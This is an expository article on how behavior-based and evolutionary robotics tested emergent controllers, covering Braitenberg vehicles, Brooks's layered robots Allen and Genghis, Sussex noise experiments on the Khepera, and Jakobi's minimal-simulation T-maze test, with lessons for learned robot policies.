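# How behavior-based and evolutionary robotics tested emergent controllers, and what carries over to learned robot policies

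## Controllers whose behavior nobody wrote down

Behavior-based robotics dates from the mid-1980s and evolutionary robotics from the early 1990s. Both produce robots with useful behavior, such as following a wall or walking, that no line of the program describes. A behavior-based engineer writes many simple modules that run at the same time, and the useful behavior arises from their combined effect in a particular place. In evolutionary robotics, a computer produces the controller by generating candidates at random, scoring them and breeding from the best. Nobody can tell what either kind of robot will do by reading its code, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to find out some other way. The same is true of the trained neural networks that control many robots in 2026.

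A controller is the program or network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. How the robot moves also depends on its body and surroundings. Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes an extreme case, in which the engineer Tad McGeer, in 1990, simulated two-legged machines that walked down a four-degree slope with no motors and no controller. Gravity powered the walk, and McGeer shaped it by choosing the leg length, leg mass and foot size.

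### A robot that seeks the light

In 1984, the Italian neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about very simple machines whose movements look purposeful. One machine has two driven wheels and a light sensor on each side at the front. Its whole controller is two wires, each connecting one sensor to one wheel's motor, so that brighter light turns the wheel faster.

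Suppose each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, and a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor reads 0.8, and the right one, a little farther from the lamp, reads 0.6. If each wheel's speed is its sensor's reading times ten centimeters per second, the left wheel rolls at 8 centimeters per second and the right wheel at 6. The robot turns toward its slower wheel, at a rate equal to the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. With the wheels ten centimeters apart, that is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. The robot turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as it moves into the dark.

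Crossing the wires makes the left wheel roll at 6 and the right wheel at 8, so the robot turns left until it faces the lamp, then drives at it faster and faster. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) shows the two paths side by side, one bending away from the light and the other into it. Braitenberg called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive, though he knew their behavior came only from the wiring.

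Neither controller contains an instruction to seek or flee light. The behavior also depends on where the sensors are mounted. If the robot had a program in place of the wires, swapping its two sensors would turn the coward into the attacker without changing a line of code. Nor does the uncrossed robot always flee light. When the lamp is exactly straight ahead, both sensors read the same, both wheels turn equally fast, and the robot runs into the lamp. The slightest disturbance turns it off that course, so an experimenter might run it all afternoon and never see this happen.

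Roboticists call such behavior emergent. The term has been used vaguely and a little mystically, but Matarić (2007), in *The Robotics Primer*, gives a concrete example of a robot with two whiskers and four rules. The robot turns right if its left whisker bends, turns left if its right whisker bends, backs up and turns left if both bend, and otherwise keeps going. When placed beside a wall, it reliably follows the wall, though its rules don't refer to walls or to following.

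A robot's behavior is emergent if an observer can see a pattern in it that the controller nowhere specifies. This is a better test than whether the behavior surprises the observer, which some researchers would use. Matarić objects that surprise wears off, so the same behavior would stop being emergent once it became familiar. Emergent behavior can be familiar to the robot's designer, and it can also be a nuisance. For example, a robot with simple rules for turning away from obstacles can get stuck in a corner, swinging left and right.

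### Layers and generations

Until the 1980s the best-known mobile robots worked differently. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, used camera images to maintain a description of its surroundings, planned a route from that description, and then moved. It operated in a specially prepared indoor space with a flat floor and a few large objects, and people kept out of its way. Planning was slow, and a plan could fail if the description was inaccurate.

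Behavior-based robotics dropped the single chain from sensing through planning to action. Its best-known form is the subsumption architecture, which Brooks (1986) described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. Brooks divided the controller into layers by behavior. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it toward distant places that look reachable. Each layer consists of small modules that pass each other short messages. A higher layer can replace the messages going into a lower one or block those coming out, while the lower layer keeps running without any information about the layers above. The robot therefore had a working controller as soon as the first layer was built, and kept one as layers were added. One assumption behind the design was that complex behavior may simply reflect a complex environment.

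Brooks still wrote the layers by hand. Evolutionary robotics automates this work with a loop, which *Evolutionary Robotics* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2015) describes. A computer first generates a population of random codes. It translates each code into a controller (sometimes into a body as well), puts the robot in its environment, lets it act for a while and computes a score from what it did. The best scorers become parents. The computer copies their codes with random changes, or mixes the codes of two parents, and tests the new generation in the same way. The loop stops when a score is good enough or a set number of tests has been run.

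A trial is one run of a controller that starts from set conditions and is judged at the end. Fitness is the score artificial evolution uses to rank controllers. The controller is usually a small neural network, a set of connected simple units, and evolution adjusts the strengths of the connections. Doncieux and colleagues favor such networks because they can take raw sensor readings, output low-level motor commands and represent almost any relation between the two, so the designer has to build in very little.

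A fitness score measures how well a robot does a task but doesn't specify how the robot should do it. Nolfi describes an experiment with a Khepera, a small laboratory robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. The robot moved in a walled arena, 60 by 35 centimeters, that contained a cylinder, and its fitness was the time it spent close to the cylinder. An engineer would probably start by writing a routine to tell cylinders from walls, which is hard because the sensor readings near the two largely overlap. In every repetition, evolution produced robots that avoided the walls and stayed near the cylinder without such a routine.

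### The reality gap, and what "deployment" meant

Evolution needs many trials, and trials on a physical robot take time and wear out the machine, so most researchers ran at least part of the process in a simulator. Much of this literature concerns the resulting reality gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the physical robot. The gap is worse than ordinary modeling error because selection rewards whatever scores well. If the simulated floor grips a little too firmly, evolution will favor gaits that depend on that grip. Doncieux and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about a real robot from a simplified model without arguing that the model suits the question.

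Usage has since shifted somewhat. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments. It uses "performance gap" for the absolute difference between a controller's expected score in simulation and its expected score in the real world, which is what "reality gap" means here. The distinction matters because the environments can differ a good deal while the scores stay close, provided the controller does not depend on the features that differ.

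In the early literature, "deployment" usually meant moving a controller from a simulator to a robot in the same laboratory, often in an arena the size of a tabletop. It rarely meant a product in a customer's home or a machine on open terrain. A claim that a controller "transferred to the real world" may therefore rest on a few runs on a clean floor under steady lighting.

### Why reading the program does not settle it

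Nolfi's Khepera also shows how little a reader can learn about a robot's behavior from a set of rules. The evolved robots' responses can be summarized in four rules: they turned left when the sensors on the right detected something, turned right when those on the left did, backed up when the front sensors did, and otherwise drove forward. These rules are nearly identical to Matarić's rules for the whisker robot, but that robot follows walls, while the Khepera leaves walls and stays near cylinders.

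This happens because each movement changes the next sensor reading. Near a wall, a left turn leaves the Khepera with a reading that triggers another left turn, and so on until the wall is behind it. Near a cylinder, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers a right turn, which leads to one that triggers a left turn, so the robot rocks back and forth without leaving. Whether it stays there depends on how sharply it turns for a given reading, which a summary in four rules leaves out. Small differences add up over many steps, and with slightly different values the robot would no longer stay at the cylinder.

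Nolfi concludes that an observer can hardly predict the behavior of such a robot before watching it run, even with a complete description of its rules, body and environment. That seems too strong as a general statement, since a little arithmetic was enough to predict which way the light-seeking robot would turn. Matarić takes the more moderate position that a full prediction would have to cover every sequence of actions in every possible environment, with noise in every sensor and motor, but that some guarantees are still possible. For example, an engineer may be able to guarantee that a team of building robots will put up a wall, even if nobody can predict which robot will lay which brick.

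When no line of code specifies a robot's behavior, we can use three kinds of evidence instead, and it helps to distinguish them. The light-seeking robot with crossed wires serves as an example.

The first is to test the behavior. An experimenter starts the robot at a hundred random spots in a room and counts how often it reaches the lamp. If it succeeds every time, that is good evidence for that robot, room and lamp, though by the usual statistical rule of thumb the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. A single success is much weaker evidence. Doncieux and colleagues similarly argue that a result seen in only one run of artificial evolution shows only that the result is possible.

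Analyzing the mechanism means finding out why the robot reaches the lamp. If the experimenter covers the left sensor, the right wheel stops and the robot circles to the right. Together with the opposite test, this indicates that the robot steers by the difference between the two readings. The experimenter can then predict, without trying it, that a second lamp could draw the robot off course. The prediction can be wrong if the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

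A proof establishes that a property holds in every case a model covers. From the wheel equations, one can prove that the crossed robot always turns toward whichever side reads brighter, which no number of trials could establish. This does not prove that the robot reaches the lamp, because driving forward also moves the lamp toward the edge of the robot's view, and faster when the lamp is closer. At 7 centimeters per second, with the lamp 30 degrees off to one side, the lamp shifts by 2 degrees per second from a meter away and about 13 degrees per second from 15 centimeters. The steering in the example corrects only 11 degrees per second. Brighter light near the lamp would sharpen the turn, so the robot may still arrive, but a proof of arrival would have to account for both effects. It would still not cover a slipping wheel or a mirror on the wall, which are outside the model.

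Each kind of evidence holds only for certain conditions. A controller's behavioral envelope is the range of conditions over which its behavior has been shown to hold, such as particular floors, lighting, and starting positions within a given distance. Early researchers had no agreed term for this. Brooks wrote of "levels of competence", but a level of competence informally specified what the robot ought to do in every environment it would meet, so it described an aim rather than a demonstrated range. He also wrote that a sensor could be used outside its "domain of applicability", and that often nobody could say analytically where that domain ended. Researchers at the University of Sussex used "envelope of noise" for random variation in a simulator.

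### Learned policies

Today these questions arise for learned policies, which are controllers made by training a neural network. Some are trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done well, often by a person steering the robot. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and a reward signal measures how well it is doing. In the standard definition for reinforcement learning, given by Aljalbout and colleagues, a policy maps what the robot can infer about its situation to an action. In practice the input is often a compact summary of camera images and joint readings. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards at each step, with later rewards counting for less.

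In reinforcement learning, the return serves the same purpose as fitness did for the evolved Khepera. It ranks outcomes without specifying how to achieve them. Nobody writes down the method for a policy trained on demonstrations either. In both cases, the behavior still depends on the body and the world as well as the network. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops when the motors draw high current. Few simulators model this drop, and a policy trained in a simulator that omits it can get less torque on the real robot than the movement requires.

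Learned policies have the same selection problem as evolved controllers. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting modeling errors and simulator quirks, and that moving it to a real robot can then endanger the robot and people nearby. Training methods have changed a great deal since the 1990s and results have improved, with policies trained in simulation beating human champions at drone racing. But simulators now run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, which also gives training far more chances to find errors that increase reward.

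## Brooks's layered robots: testing each layer on the real machine

Rodney Brooks, who developed the subsumption architecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built his controllers one layer at a time. Because each layer works without the layers above it, he could run the bottom layer on a robot and correct it until the robot behaved well before writing the next one. Brooks expected layers tested this way to keep working as the controller grew, but this was only partly true of the robots that he and his students built.

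### How one layer overrides another

The modules in a layer are finite state machines, small programs that are always in one of a few states and move to another when a particular event occurs. Brooks augmented them with timers and registers that each hold one value. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes the version that ran on a six-legged robot. The machines send each other messages of at most 8 bits along fixed connections, or wires. A message that arrives at a register replaces whatever was there. The machine can change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out, and in the new state it may compute something from its registers and send the result onward. Some machines read sensors directly, and some send commands directly to motors.

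An engineer adds a layer by connecting new wires to old ones. In what Brooks called inhibition, a message on the new wire blocks messages on the old one for a short time. In suppression, the new message also replaces the blocked ones, and the receiving machine handles it as if it had come from the usual sender.

Brooks's first layered robot, Allen, was a wheeled machine about 43 centimeters across and 76 centimeters high, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured distance by timing echoes. In its bottom layer, the "runaway" module sent the motors a command to move away whenever objects were too close. The wandering layer above picked a new heading every ten seconds or so, and its "avoid" module adjusted that heading to steer around obstacles. The resulting command suppressed runaway's command at the input to the motor module, so runaway kept computing but its results didn't reach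 the wheels.

On Allen, a single message from the avoid module kept control of that input for 1.5 seconds. On Brooks's later six-legged robot, suppression and inhibition lasted only two ticks of a 0.04-second clock, so an upper machine had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower machine's messages got through again within about 0.08 seconds.

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* attributes some of the robot's robustness to the lower layers, whose commands still get through and produce sensible behavior when a higher layer fails to produce a result in time. This doesn't protect against a higher layer that sends wrong commands at full speed, because it blocks the lower layer's commands for as long as it runs, and nothing in the architecture checks what the commands contain. Engineers who now put a simple fallback controller underneath a learned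 policy face the same problem.

### Debug a layer, then leave it alone

Brooks wires the controller in layers, so he can test it as he adds each one. He first builds a complete controller for the lowest level of competence, debugs it thoroughly, and never alters it again. The next layer may read data from the first and put messages on its wires, and the two together should reach the second level of competence. He debugs the pair, then repeats the process for each further layer. If the robot starts to misbehave after an addition, the fault is probably in the new layer or its connections. This helps because nobody can tell how the whole controller will behave by reading its code.

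Brooks is known for insisting on real robots, but he first tried the procedure in a simulator because Allen and its radio links weren't finished. The 1985 memo version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* reports tests of the two lowest layers and part of the third. In the simulator, every turn and forward movement could be off by up to 5 percent, and sonar beams could bounce off several walls or never return. Brooks wrote that anything less realistic leads to incorrect control algorithms. The memo's evidence consists of example paths. In one, the robot wanders without hitting anything. In others, it heads for two commanded goals, comes close to them, and goes back to wandering.

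By the time the journal version appeared in March 1986, the controller had driven a physical robot around laboratory areas and computer machine rooms. At least one detail of the lowest layer had also changed. In the memo, each object the sonar detects pushes the robot away with a force that falls off as the fifth power of distance, but in the journal version the force falls off as the square. Doubling the distance cuts the push to a thirty-second of its strength under the first rule and to a quarter under the second, so the later rule gives distant objects much more influence. Whether or not the physical robot prompted the change, the layer that Brooks froze differed from the one that had run well in the simulator.

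### Genghis, from standing to following people

The most detailed example is Genghis, the six-legged robot of the 1989 paper. It was about 35 centimeters long and weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it, with a crude measurement of the force on each motor. The robot also had two whiskers, two inclinometers to measure its tilt, and six forward-facing infrared sensors. Although the paper's title uses the word "evolved", Brooks designed every addition by hand, without artificial evolution.

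He made eight additions, which brought the controller to 57 machines. None of them required a change to the machines already there.

| Addition | New machines | Total | What the robot could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Take up a stance when switched on |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walk, but pitch and roll heavily over obstacles |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Ease off a leg that presses too hard as it comes down |
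| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lift a leg higher on the step after it meets resistance |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Raise the front legs higher for an obstacle ahead |
| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Stop sagging further when already tilted steeply |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walk only when something moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Turn toward the movement and follow it |

No machine in the walking network is dedicated to pushing the body forward. One machine signals the legs to lift in a fixed order. A lifted leg swings forward by reflex, and another reflex puts it down. Meanwhile, a balancing machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and nudges the legs in whichever direction brings the sum closer to zero. While a leg is in the air, its own reflex suppresses the nudge. Suppose all six legs start straight out, and three lift and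 swing forward by 15 degrees. The sum is now 45, and it returns to zero only when the other three have each swung back by 15 degrees. Those three have their feet on the floor, so the body moves forward.

Brooks did, however, program the gait explicitly. He tried two versions of the state machine that sets the order in which the legs lift. One lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, and the other lifts a single leg every 0.4 seconds, so both complete a cycle in 2.4 seconds. He could swap one for the other without changing the rest of the network.

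Brooks measured the robot's steadiness at three stages on a flat surface with a single obstacle 5 centimeters high, which he called a standard obstacle course. He recorded the inclinometer readings over 12 seconds and calculated their standard deviation. For pitch, the tilt from front to back, it was 3.592 with simple walking, 2.325 after force balancing was added and 1.921 after pitch stabilization was added, a total drop of almost half. For roll, the tilt from side to side, the figures were 0.624, 0.451 and 0.458.

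These data are limited. Twelve seconds is only five cycles of the gait, and Brooks doesn't say how many runs are behind each figure, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between runs. The inclinometers could register only sixteen values over a range of about 35 degrees, or roughly one every two degrees, which makes the roll figures especially uncertain. The second drop in pitch may also have more than one cause, because leg lifting and the whiskers come between force balancing and pitch stabilization, and they may have contributed if Brooks ran the additions in the order he lists them. Still, the large first drop is in the direction expected from the design, and it was measured on a real robot climbing over an obstacle.

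The pitch stabilizer corrects a fault in force balancing. When the robot tilted steeply, the legs at one end carried most of the weight. The high force readings made the controller lift those legs a little, so the robot sagged and tilted even more. Brooks left force balancing unchanged and added two machines that inhibit its output when they detect a steep tilt. Because he could switch off the later machines selectively, he could still run the older controller for comparison.

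This supports the procedure, but it also shows that a "debugged" layer could still do harm in some conditions. Force balancing was a finished addition that made the robot measurably steadier on the test course, but it made matters worse at steep angles, so it worked in a narrower range of conditions than its good average suggested.

Brooks gives no measurements for the two prowling additions. With the first, the robot sits still until its infrared sensors detect movement, then walks forward a little. The second shortens the backward swing of the legs on the side where the movement is, so the robot turns that way. Brooks reports that Genghis could then follow a slow-walking person, but he doesn't give the number of attempts or the distance, or describe how it failed. The paper is good enough evidence that Genghis can follow a person, but readers can't use it to estimate how often it would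 succeed.

### Brooks's case against simulation

Brooks stated his objections to simulators most plainly in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992). He argued that researchers who don't regularly check their work on a physical robot will spend much of their effort on problems that never occur on one. He also thought a program that works well on a simulated robot would almost certainly fail on a real one, because real-world sensing and movement are so hard to simulate.

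In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks describes how Jonathan Connell, then at MIT, found that his robot's compass gave different directions for north in different parts of its work area. The error was constant at any one spot, but nobody could have predicted it without taking that sensor, or a similar one, there. Someone writing a simulator would probably have modeled an imperfect compass by adding a random error to each reading. A robot can average out random errors by taking more readings before it moves, but this doesn't remove an error that is constant at that spot. A controller that relied on averaging would therefore work in the simulator and get lost in the building.

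Brooks adds that the range of the compass errors was fairly easy to measure. A simulator could therefore include errors across that range. Researchers at the University of Sussex later replied to him with a similar argument, that a simulation can be good enough if it randomly varies whatever the controller should not depend on.

Brooks's second argument was too strong as a prediction. Policies trained in simulation now beat human champions at drone racing, and Allen's own controller had moved from a simulator to real laboratories within months. His first argument holds up better because it concerns what researchers choose to work on, which doesn't depend on how good simulators become. Working only on hardware also limits how much testing researchers can do. A physical test includes all the friction and sensor error that a simulator might leave out, but each run takes an experimenter's time,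 and Brooks's published measurements of Genghis cover three stages of 12 seconds each. A simulator could have run the same course a thousand times from different starting positions, though with less assurance about any single run.

### Whether tested layers stay trustworthy

Higher layers can override a frozen layer even though its code stays the same, and in Allen this happens as early as the third layer. Before the robot sets off toward a goal, the "grabber" module stops the motors and inhibits several wires in the lower layers, so that the robot stands still while it takes stable readings. The 1985 memo acknowledges that for about two seconds the robot cannot avoid approaching objects. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers nearly three meters in that time. Another module inhibits the collision reflex while the robot turns on the spot at the end of its journey, on the grounds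 that a robot that isn't moving forward can't drive into anything. Both choices are reasonable, but the bottom layer's purpose was to avoid contact with objects, whether they moved or not. Someone who had tested that layer for a week would have been wrong to assume that the finished robot always did so.

New layers also change where a robot goes. With only its bottom layer, Allen stays put until something comes near. Once a higher layer makes it explore, it meets far more walls and furniture, at far more angles. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that a robot steering by sonar can hit an obstacle when the sound glances off a smooth surface and no echo comes back. He adds that keeping a record of recently detected walls would sometimes help, but controllers in Brooks's style store as little as possible. The bottom layer could have this weakness from the start and show it only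 when a higher layer drives the robot past a smooth wall at the wrong angle.

Erann Gat, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also quotes at length from a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried to build with the subsumption architecture. Hartley's main complaint was that it isn't modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers can't design the layers independently, and the layers become increasingly complex. Even a small change to a low-level behavior or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. This is a serious problem because the method depends on leaving the lower layers unchanged. If engineers replace a worn-out motor with one that pulls a little harder, the earlier tests of the bottom layer and every layer above it no longer quite apply.

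Brooks had proposed cutting the direct links between modules and letting them "communicate through the world", so that one behavior would respond to the physical effects of another. Hartley found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world can call for different actions depending on the context. He also questioned the ranking of the layers, because calling one behavior higher than another is sometimes artificial, and sometimes the lower one should win. In Allen, the layers above collision avoidance could switch it off, even though it seems an obvious candidate to override the others.

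Building a controller upward, layer by layer, guarantees tests of only some combinations of active layers. Suppose a controller has five layers, each either active or silent at any moment. That makes 32 combinations, and the procedure guarantees a test of five: the first layer alone, the first two together, and so on up to all five. Runs of the complete robot will pass through some of the other 27, but not necessarily any particular one. With ten layers there are 1,024 combinations and ten guaranteed tests. Many of the untested combinations will be harmless because the layers involved drive different motors or never act at the same time, but someone has to check that. The order in which layers switch on and off can also matter, and this calculation leaves it out.

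Herbert, the most ambitious of the MIT robots, was designed to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. Connell described it in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1990). More than 40 behaviors ran on a network of 24 processors. They located cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and found the way home with a compass and an array of proximity sensors. Connell also tightened Brooks's scheme so that the behaviors didn't communicate with one another internally.

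According to Gat, Herbert was very unreliable, and there is no record of it ever completing a can retrieval without a flaw. He still calls its abilities impressive even by the standards of the late 1990s, when he was writing, and says no other subsumption robot had matched them. He suspects the architecture had reached its limit because it offers no way to manage complexity.

Gat compares Herbert with two robots that ran many dozens of trials without failing. Tooth, from 1989, was 30 centimeters long and had about 4,000 bytes of memory. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up, and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later, Rocky III did something similar outdoors. Their controllers also had layers, but a higher layer gave the lower one input or advice instead of replacing its results, so the lower layer still did its own job before commands reached the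 motors. But giving either robot a different task required rewriting its control program.

The comparison supports Hartley's complaint but doesn't settle it. As Gat acknowledges, Herbert had the harder job because it had to find its cans with a vision system based on projected light. Gat had also developed a rival architecture, so he was not a fully neutral witness, and the absence of a recorded flawless run is weaker evidence than a published count of failures would be. Tooth and Rocky III have a good record, but if "many dozens" means sixty trials, their true failure rate could still be about 5 percent by the rule of thumb from the first section.

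### What Brooks left to observation

Brooks's *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* describes two problems with all the schemes for combining behaviors, including his own. Nobody knew how well they would scale, and nobody had analytic tools for predicting what conflicts and other unexpected interactions would arise when an engineer put behaviors together. Brooks took some comfort from biology, since evolution hasn't removed such bugs either. Animals torn between two suitable behaviors sometimes do a third that makes no sense in the situation.

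Brooks suggested defining a single behavior by the robot's own sensor readings. Wall following, for example, could mean keeping the readings of three sonars on one side of the robot within set ranges. An engineer would normally define it as staying within some distance of a wall, but the robot can't measure that distance exactly. With Brooks's definition, the engineer would consider every possible world that could have produced each allowed set of readings, and show that the robot's next action always leads to another allowed set. The robot wouldn't have to calculate any uncertainties, because the engineer would have dealt with them beforehand.

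A proof of this kind would cover many situations that no experimenter had tried, within the limits the engineer set on the possible worlds. Brooks proposed it as a direction for research but didn't carry it out for Allen or Genghis, and it would have covered only one behavior at a time. He and his students had to run the robots to find out what happened when one used force balancing on a steep slope, or when forty behaviors shared one robot in an office.

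## Khepera and gantry robots at Sussex: random variation as a test of what a controller relies on

Brooks could test every layer on the real robot because he had only one controller at a time, but artificial evolution has to score many thousands. Meeden and Kumar (1998), in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics*, estimate that one generation on a physical robot can take an hour and a full run several days. Researchers at the University of Sussex therefore scored most of their controllers in simulators, despite Brooks's objections. By 1997 Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student there, had concluded that a simulator can be very crude as long as its designer randomly varies the right things.

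### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi began with a detailed simulator. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey measured how a Khepera's motors and sensors behaved and fitted equations to the data. To compute each infrared reading, their simulator traced ten rays from the sensor, spread over 180 degrees, and added up the reflections from whatever the rays hit. The researchers also measured noise, the random variation in a sensor's readings or a wheel's speed when nothing else changes.

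The Sussex researchers evolved controllers for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimeter square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. For each task, they ran evolution five times without noise, five times with noise at the measured level, and five times with twice that level. They then copied the resulting controllers to a real Khepera and scored each out of ten on how closely its real behavior matched its simulated behavior.

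Controllers evolved with measured noise received average marks of 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking the light. Without noise the averages were 6.2 and 5.6, and with double noise they were 6.8 and 5.4. The experimenters assigned the marks by judgment, each average covers only five controllers, and the individual marks overlap. One controller evolved without noise got an 8, and one evolved with measured noise got a 6. Two of the failures are more informative than the averages, because Jakobi and his colleagues could explain them.

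One controller, evolved without noise, scored well by circling the arena with turns of exactly 90 degrees. A noiseless simulated robot always responds identically to the same situation, so it could repeat this circuit forever. The real Khepera never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit. The controller also ignored one side of the robot, so the robot ran into things once it had drifted.

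The other, evolved with double noise, was a light seeker much like Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both light sensors were barely lit, and the network treated such weak signals as no light. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough for the network to respond, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and sometimes backed away from it into the rear wall.

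Husbands and Harvey had suggested that extra noise might help, since a controller that copes with more uncertainty than the real robot has should also cope with a simulator's errors. The light seeker shows how this can go wrong, because the extra noise was present in every trial and evolution could produce a controller that needed it.

In *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*, also from 1995, Miglino, Lund and Nolfi built their simulator from recorded data instead of equations, sampling the world through the robot's own sensors and motors. Recordings include the differences between individual sensors, which the Sussex equations left out. But recordings are specific to the objects and surroundings sampled, and Jakobi and colleagues preferred equations because these carry over more easily to a new environment. Even on the Khepera, though, they had trouble simulating how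 the infrared and light readings interfere with each other, and they thought more complex robots would still need evolution in the real world.

### What a controller may depend on

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) begins by redefining success. A controller crosses the reality gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, whether or not it moves as it did in the simulator. This standard is more practical than the 1995 marks for similarity. In their survey *Evolutionary Robotics*, Meyer, Husbands and Harvey describe a small Lego robot that explored its arena well, though it would have got a poor mark for similarity because its paths differed significantly from the simulated ones.

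Any simulator leaves out some features of the world and models the rest inaccurately. The designer chooses which interactions between robot and environment to model, and Jakobi calls these the base set. For a robot with infrared sensors, the base set might include how a sensor responds to a nearby wall and how the wheels respond to a command. The simulator also needs many details with no basis in reality, because a program has to return some number for every reading. Jakobi calls these implementation aspects.

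Suppose the designer knows only that a camera pixel aimed at a black wall returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulator could return 7 every time, or a new random value at every step. The range belongs to the base set, but how the simulator picks values within it is an implementation aspect, and a controller that depends on how they are picked may fail on the real robot.

A controller is base set exclusive if its behavior depends only on the base set and not on the rest of the simulator. It is base set robust if it can do its task despite the differences between the modeled base set and the real one. Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will work on the real robot. This is true almost by definition, since the controller doesn't depend on anything outside the base set and tolerates the errors within it. He concedes that he can't make a much stronger claim about robustness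 in general, because the error a controller can tolerate depends on the task and on how the controller does it. Feedback usually helps, as when a robot keeps correcting its course toward a lamp.

The part that experiments can test is Jakobi's recipe for making evolution produce such controllers:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behavior, write it down explicitly, and build a simulator that includes a model of it.
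2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can score well every time unless it ignores them.
3. Vary every base set aspect at random from trial to trial as well, by enough to cover the likely errors in the model but not by so much that evolution fails.

The radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis is that controllers that score reliably well in a simulator built this way will transfer to the real robot, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. Since accuracy no longer matters much, the designer can choose the smallest sufficient base set and the fastest way to compute it. Jakobi calls the result a minimal simulation. Engineers who train policies in simulation now use a related technique, domain randomization.

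The light seeker shows why the variation has to be between trials. Suppose the designer doesn't know how the floor reflects light and makes the simulated reflection flicker at random. If it flickers in every trial, controllers can evolve to depend on the flicker. Suppose instead that, out of ten trials, the floor flickers in three, stays dark in three and stays bright in four. A controller that needs the flicker succeeds in only three trials and gets about 30 percent of the available score, so evolution favors a controller that ignores the floor and can get the full score.

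Noise within a trial is still necessary, because real sensors and motors have it. But Jakobi treats its level as part of the base set and gives it a new value at the start of each trial. The mistake in the double-noise runs was to hold it at one unrealistic level throughout evolution.

Jakobi acknowledges a gap in the argument. It may be hard to ensure that all the random versions of a feature have nothing in common, and evolved controllers could rely on whatever the versions share. A controller might also detect which version it faces and adapt. He replies that controllers that ignore a sufficiently unreliable feature will evolve much more easily than controllers that exploit it. This judgment about how evolution searches is plausible, but only tests on real robots can support it.

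### A T-maze made from two corridors

Jakobi's first test gave the Khepera a task that requires memory. The robot drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes through a beam of light that shines from the left or the right. At the junction it has to turn toward the side the light came from. By then it has left the beam, so a controller that only reacts to its current sensor readings can't determine which way to turn.

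Jakobi's simulator modeled an endless straight corridor instead of the T-maze. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimeters, so almost everywhere in the maze they return the same readings as in such a corridor. The simulator also modeled the robot's movement and the difference between bright and normal light. The program had about 300 lines and two tables with 152 numbers in total.

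In each trial the simulated robot drives down a corridor past the light. After a set distance the program turns it by 90 degrees and moves it to the middle of a second corridor, where it has a wall ahead and open corridor on both sides, as it would at a real junction. The simulated wall behind it is unbroken, but in the real maze the first corridor opens there. Jakobi therefore made the sensors facing this stretch of wall return their maximum value in some trials, a low value in others, and random values in others. A controller could do well in all the trials only if its decision at the junction didn't depend on what was behind the robot.

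He also drew new values for other features at the start of every trial:

| Feature | Range | Jakobi's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation aspect |
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Starting direction | Within 22.5 degrees of straight ahead | Implementation aspect |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm | Implementation aspect |
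| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Distance beyond which an infrared sensor reads zero | About 7.1 to 10.1 cm | Base set aspect |
| Distance below which it reads its maximum | About 4.1 to 6.1 cm | Base set aspect |

A random offset to the wheel speeds, different in each trial, also made the robot curve when it should have gone straight. The table's classification of corridor width is a little odd, since real corridors have widths. Jakobi's point is that the simulator needs some width to run, and he didn't want a controller to depend on any particular one.

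A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials of 15 simulated seconds each. The score for a trial was the distance the robot traveled, plus a bonus of 100 if it turned the right way. Evolution consistently found nearly optimal networks within about 1,000 generations. A run took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot.

Jakobi then put one typical network on a Khepera and filmed 60 consecutive trials from above. He ran 20 trials at each of three corridor widths, 11, 18 and 23 centimeters, with the light on each side half the time. The robot turned the correct way in all 60. Its paths spread out more in the wider corridors, where it sometimes had to turn more than 90 degrees to enter the correct arm.

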